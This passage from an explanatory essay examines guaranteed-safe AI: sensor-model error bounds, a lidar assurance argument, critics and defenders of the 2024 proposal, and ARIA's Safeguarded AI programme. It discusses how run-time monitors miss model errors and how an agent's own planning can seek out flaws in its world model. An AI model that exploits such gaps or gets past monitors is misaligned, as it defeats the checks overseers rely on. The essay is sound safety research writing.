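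The solution is to put a set of distributions into the model, such as those with standard deviations from 4 to 6 cm, and to call the model wrong only if the real distribution lies outside the set. Small measurement errors then don't make the model wrong, and ε has to cover only what the set leaves out, such as a window. The drawback is that the verifier must prove safety for the worst distribution in the set.

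Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest making guarantees more reliable by verifying the system for a short period and requiring a new proof before it continues. This makes each proof easier, but it doesn't by itself reduce the risk over an hour. With ε at one in a million, a ten-second period has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a model error, but an hour contains 360 such periods, so the total chance is again 3.5%.

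The total falls only if a monitor detects model errors in time. To get from 3.5% to 1 in 10,000, it would have to catch all but about one in 350 of them. The monitors described earlier compare readings with predictions, so they miss a misplaced wall, a constant bias and a slow drift. Detection also isn't enough if the backup relies on the same wrong estimate, as the Schiaparelli crash showed.

### One claim, written out

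An assurance argument lists everything that has to be true for a safety claim to hold, with the evidence for each item. The claim here is that no obstacle is within 20 m of a car whenever its software reports "clear". A car travelling at 50 km/h can stop in about that distance if it starts braking within half a second.

Suppose its lidar has beams 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically. At 20 m the beams are 7 cm apart horizontally and 14 cm vertically, so at least 12 of them hit an obstacle 30 cm wide and 50 cm tall. The software reports an obstacle if at least four beams return an echo from it. These figures are illustrative.

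| Assumption | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Only obstacles of at least 30 by 50 cm matter | A judgement about harm | A person lying on the road is lower than 50 cm |
| At least 12 beams hit the obstacle | Geometry and a survey of the lidar's mounting | A tilt of 1° moves the beams by 35 cm at 20 m |
| Each of those beams returns an echo 98% of the time | Bench tests on panels | Black, wet or mirror-like surfaces |
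| Missing echoes are independent between beams | Almost none | One dark coat or a dirty lens affects every beam |
| The measured ranges are right | Bench tests | Glass, or an attacker's laser |
| The scan is recent, and the lidar is of the type that engineers tested | Time stamps and purchase records | Frozen output, or a substituted part |
| The software applies the rule correctly | A formal proof | A hardware fault |
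| Driving conditions match the test conditions | A run-time monitor | A change that the monitor can't detect |

The weakest assumption is that echoes go missing independently of each other. The software misses an obstacle only when at least nine of the 12 echoes are missing, which happens about once in 10 trillion scans if the assumption is true. But if one obstacle in 10,000 has a surface that returns no echoes, the software misses one obstacle in 10,000, a billion times as often, and the formal proof about the software does not change that rate.

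To show that at most 1 in 10,000 obstacles has such a surface, testers need to scan about 30,000 different obstacles without a complete miss. Repeated scans of the same obstacle don't count, and the sample must resemble the obstacles the car will encounter. The argument therefore depends on knowing how common dark coats are, which is a smaller version of the scene prior problem that made cameras so difficult.

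The software could avoid this by reporting "clear" only if every beam aimed at the road returns an echo from the road at the expected distance, or from something more than 20 m away. It would treat a missing echo as "unknown", and the car would brake. Safety would then not depend on dark surfaces returning an echo or on missing echoes being independent. The rule can still fail when the lidar returns a convincing echo from the wrong place, such as the room behind the window in Oxford.

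The cautious rule would make the car brake more often. The beam from a lidar mounted 1.8 m above the ground hits the road 20 m away at an angle of only 5°, and a wet road reflects most of the light away from the sensor. In rain the car might brake unnecessarily every few seconds, so its designers would have to decide how much of its usefulness to give up.

### What satellite navigation had

The lidar argument concerns only distances, but guaranteed-safe AI aims at much broader systems. It therefore helps to compare the conditions that let engineers certify satellite navigation with those of an open-ended AI agent, such as one that handles a company's purchasing, writes its software and deals with customers.

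| Condition | Satellite navigation | Open-ended AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| The state has a physical definition | Position in metres, with a 35 m vertical limit | "Harm" has disputed edge cases |
| Someone can find out the truth later | A global network reconstructs each satellite's orbit | Nobody may ever learn what a piece of advice led to |
| The threats fit on a list | Eight categories | New software and new plans bring new ways to fail |
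| Redundant measurements check one another | Ten satellites for four unknowns | Many documents may repeat one wrong source |
| Operating history gives fault rates | About 263,000 satellite-hours a year | A new version may behave differently, so the record starts again |
| Refusing is safe | The pilot diverts or uses another landing aid | Refusing to answer is easy, but stopping halfway through a task may do damage |
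| Nobody chooses the errors | True except for spoofing | The agent's own planning can seek them out |

The first condition matters most, because nobody can test a sensor model without a defined state. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about what counts as harm. Engineers could define narrower states, such as a bank account's balance, and prove claims about them.

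The last condition changes the meaning of ε. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans, each with a real risk of 1 in 1,000, and the world model understates the risk of only one of them, by a factor of 100. Tests on randomly chosen plans would run into that error about once in 1,000 tries, but a planner that picks the plan with the lowest computed risk would choose that plan every time. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same problem for safety specifications as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once it becomes a target. Their formal definition of a world model also allows for an agent that acts on its own sensors, for example by moving a camera, but developers still have to anticipate such actions.

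Some useful systems are much closer to satellite navigation. An electric grid, for example, has a physical state, well-understood laws and more meters than unknowns, and its operators can disconnect customers as a fallback. It does not meet the last condition, because an attacker can falsify its meter readings.

Even for such systems, someone has to keep checking that the conditions hold. *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that engineers validated under certain sensing assumptions. If visibility worsens, the vehicle has to detect the change and determine how it affects safe operation. A model that has only learned that fog and collisions occur together can't determine that effect. A sensor model that includes visibility in its state can, because it gives the probability of missing an obstacle at each level of visibility.

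### Critics and defenders

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even with a proof relative to a world model, the developer still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that time asking directly what could go wrong, though he supports using formal verification alongside other methods.

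Another critic, Andrew Dickson, argues that any proof will be about a crude simplification of the world, and that applying the proof would require detailed, complete data about the starting conditions. He points to the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers proved that its software was free of certain design errors but proved nothing about the landing.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She says the model has to be sound, meaning that everything it implies is true, but it doesn't have to be exact. A model that says only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. The starting conditions can likewise be a range of possibilities.

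Ammann has the better argument about starting conditions. Safety doesn't require the complete data that Dickson demands. A landing aircraft, for example, doesn't need to know its exact height, only a reliable bound on the error in its estimate. A Bayesian filter with a good sensor model produces such bounds. But the bounds then depend on the sensor model, so Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem has moved there.

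Replacing one problem with another can be progress if the new problem is easier to test. Aviation engineers replaced an untestable claim about rare position errors with a satellite fault rate and the tail of an error distribution, both of which they could measure. The lidar argument replaced a claim about safety with a question about surfaces, which is clear but takes a lot of work to answer. For a camera that has to recognise pedestrians, or an agent that has to avoid harm, the new question is about as hard as the old one.

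Soundness alone is also easy to achieve, since a model that allows everything, such as the Level 5 sensor's, is sound. The two sides disagree about whether a model can be wide enough to include the truth and still narrow enough to permit useful actions. For example, Scarbro and Mangal's obstacle-avoiding robot failed less often with a range of beliefs than with a single one, but it got stuck more often. Engineers can measure this trade-off for each application, but neither side has measured it for the systems it cares about most.

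Ammann cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind as evidence that simple models can be good enough. Its developers trained it in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and it beats most people. She notes that the simplification has no certified error bound. The robot therefore shows that a crude model can be useful, but not that its error can be bounded. The stakes are also low, since the robot loses only a point when a prediction is bad.

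Ammann replies to Dickson's complaint that guarantees will cover only short periods by saying that short periods can be enough. In a design called black-box simplex, the verifier checks that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety after the next two steps, without having to prove that the advanced controller is safe forever. For a car at 50 km/h that needs 12 m to brake and covers 1.4 m per step, the advanced controller may continue as long as the gap to the obstacle ahead is more than 15 m. The calculation is easy, but the car knows the gap only from its sensors, so the check passes if the lidar has missed the obstacle.

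The two sides also disagree about how strong a guarantee the proposal involves. Dickson takes it to be a failure rate of 0%. Martinez Suñe replies that the 2024 paper doesn't rely on this, and the paper's definition does allow an upper bound on the probability of failure. The definition also allows a calculation that only converges on the right answer as computing time increases, and Ammann concedes that such a calculation may miss some possibilities when it stops. Particle filters and the scene searches of 3DP3 and Bayes3D are calculations of this kind, so their output wouldn't be a firm bound even if the sensor model were correct.

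Dalrymple and colleagues credit Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark with an approach that responds to the difficulty of modelling the world by building things that are simpler to model. Engineers start with simple provable components, including sensors, and combine them into larger systems whose proofs rely on those of the parts. They can apply the same idea to a sensor's surroundings. A warehouse owner can turn the weakest assumptions in the lidar argument into enforceable rules by requiring reflective vests and putting tape on every glass door, but a city can't do this for everyone who crosses its roads.

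Ammann accepts limits of this kind. She considers the approach best suited to domains with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as grids and supply chains, and poorly suited to chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. Limiting the scope in this way largely avoids the critics' objections to modelling chatbots and human behaviour, but it also removes much of the case for the approach as a general answer to advanced AI. She argues that narrow successes would still help by protecting infrastructure from AI systems and from people who misuse them.

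### ARIA's programme in 2026

The largest published plan to test these ideas came from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder. Its £59 million programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper. One aim was to show AI working in physical systems, such as energy grids, with quantitative safety guarantees.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced in November that ARIA was moving its funding from specialised AI systems to tools for modelling and proof, because general AI systems had improved faster than the agency expected. The programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, says that the agency then also dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment. Projects from the first phase continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains.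 Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

The programme's second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), explains the new direction. Ammann writes that £18 million has moved to the tools, and that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper" has become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where formal methods have a track record. Researchers funded by the US defence agency DARPA verified software components, including on a crewed helicopter, that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. ARIA invited proposals for verifying security-critical software until 1 July 2026. Energy, transport and medical devices are to follow as the tools mature.

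The change makes sense for proofs, but it postpones the question of sensors. A proof about software seldom needs a likelihood, because the program's state is in the computer's memory, where a verifier can usually treat it as known exactly. There are exceptions, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention attackers who defeated verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware that the proofs had not modelled.

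Two parts of the second thesis are relevant to sensors. The first is a modelling language that can represent both known probabilities and uncertainty about probabilities. A sensor model that uses a set of distributions needs both. The second is run-time monitoring, in which software checks whether incoming observations are consistent with the mathematical model and flags possible dangers. Ammann presents monitoring as an additional layer of defence. For physical systems, she describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a guarantee for the three together. Such a guarantee would have to account for the probability that the monitor misses a model error, but the thesis gives no target for it.

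Ammann expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce, so people would have to check the specifications and assumptions most carefully. In the lidar argument, AI could write the proof about the software and might suggest untested surfaces, but it couldn't replace the measurements of the 30,000 obstacles, which have to come from real surfaces. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann lists whether to hold another call for applications that year as an open question.
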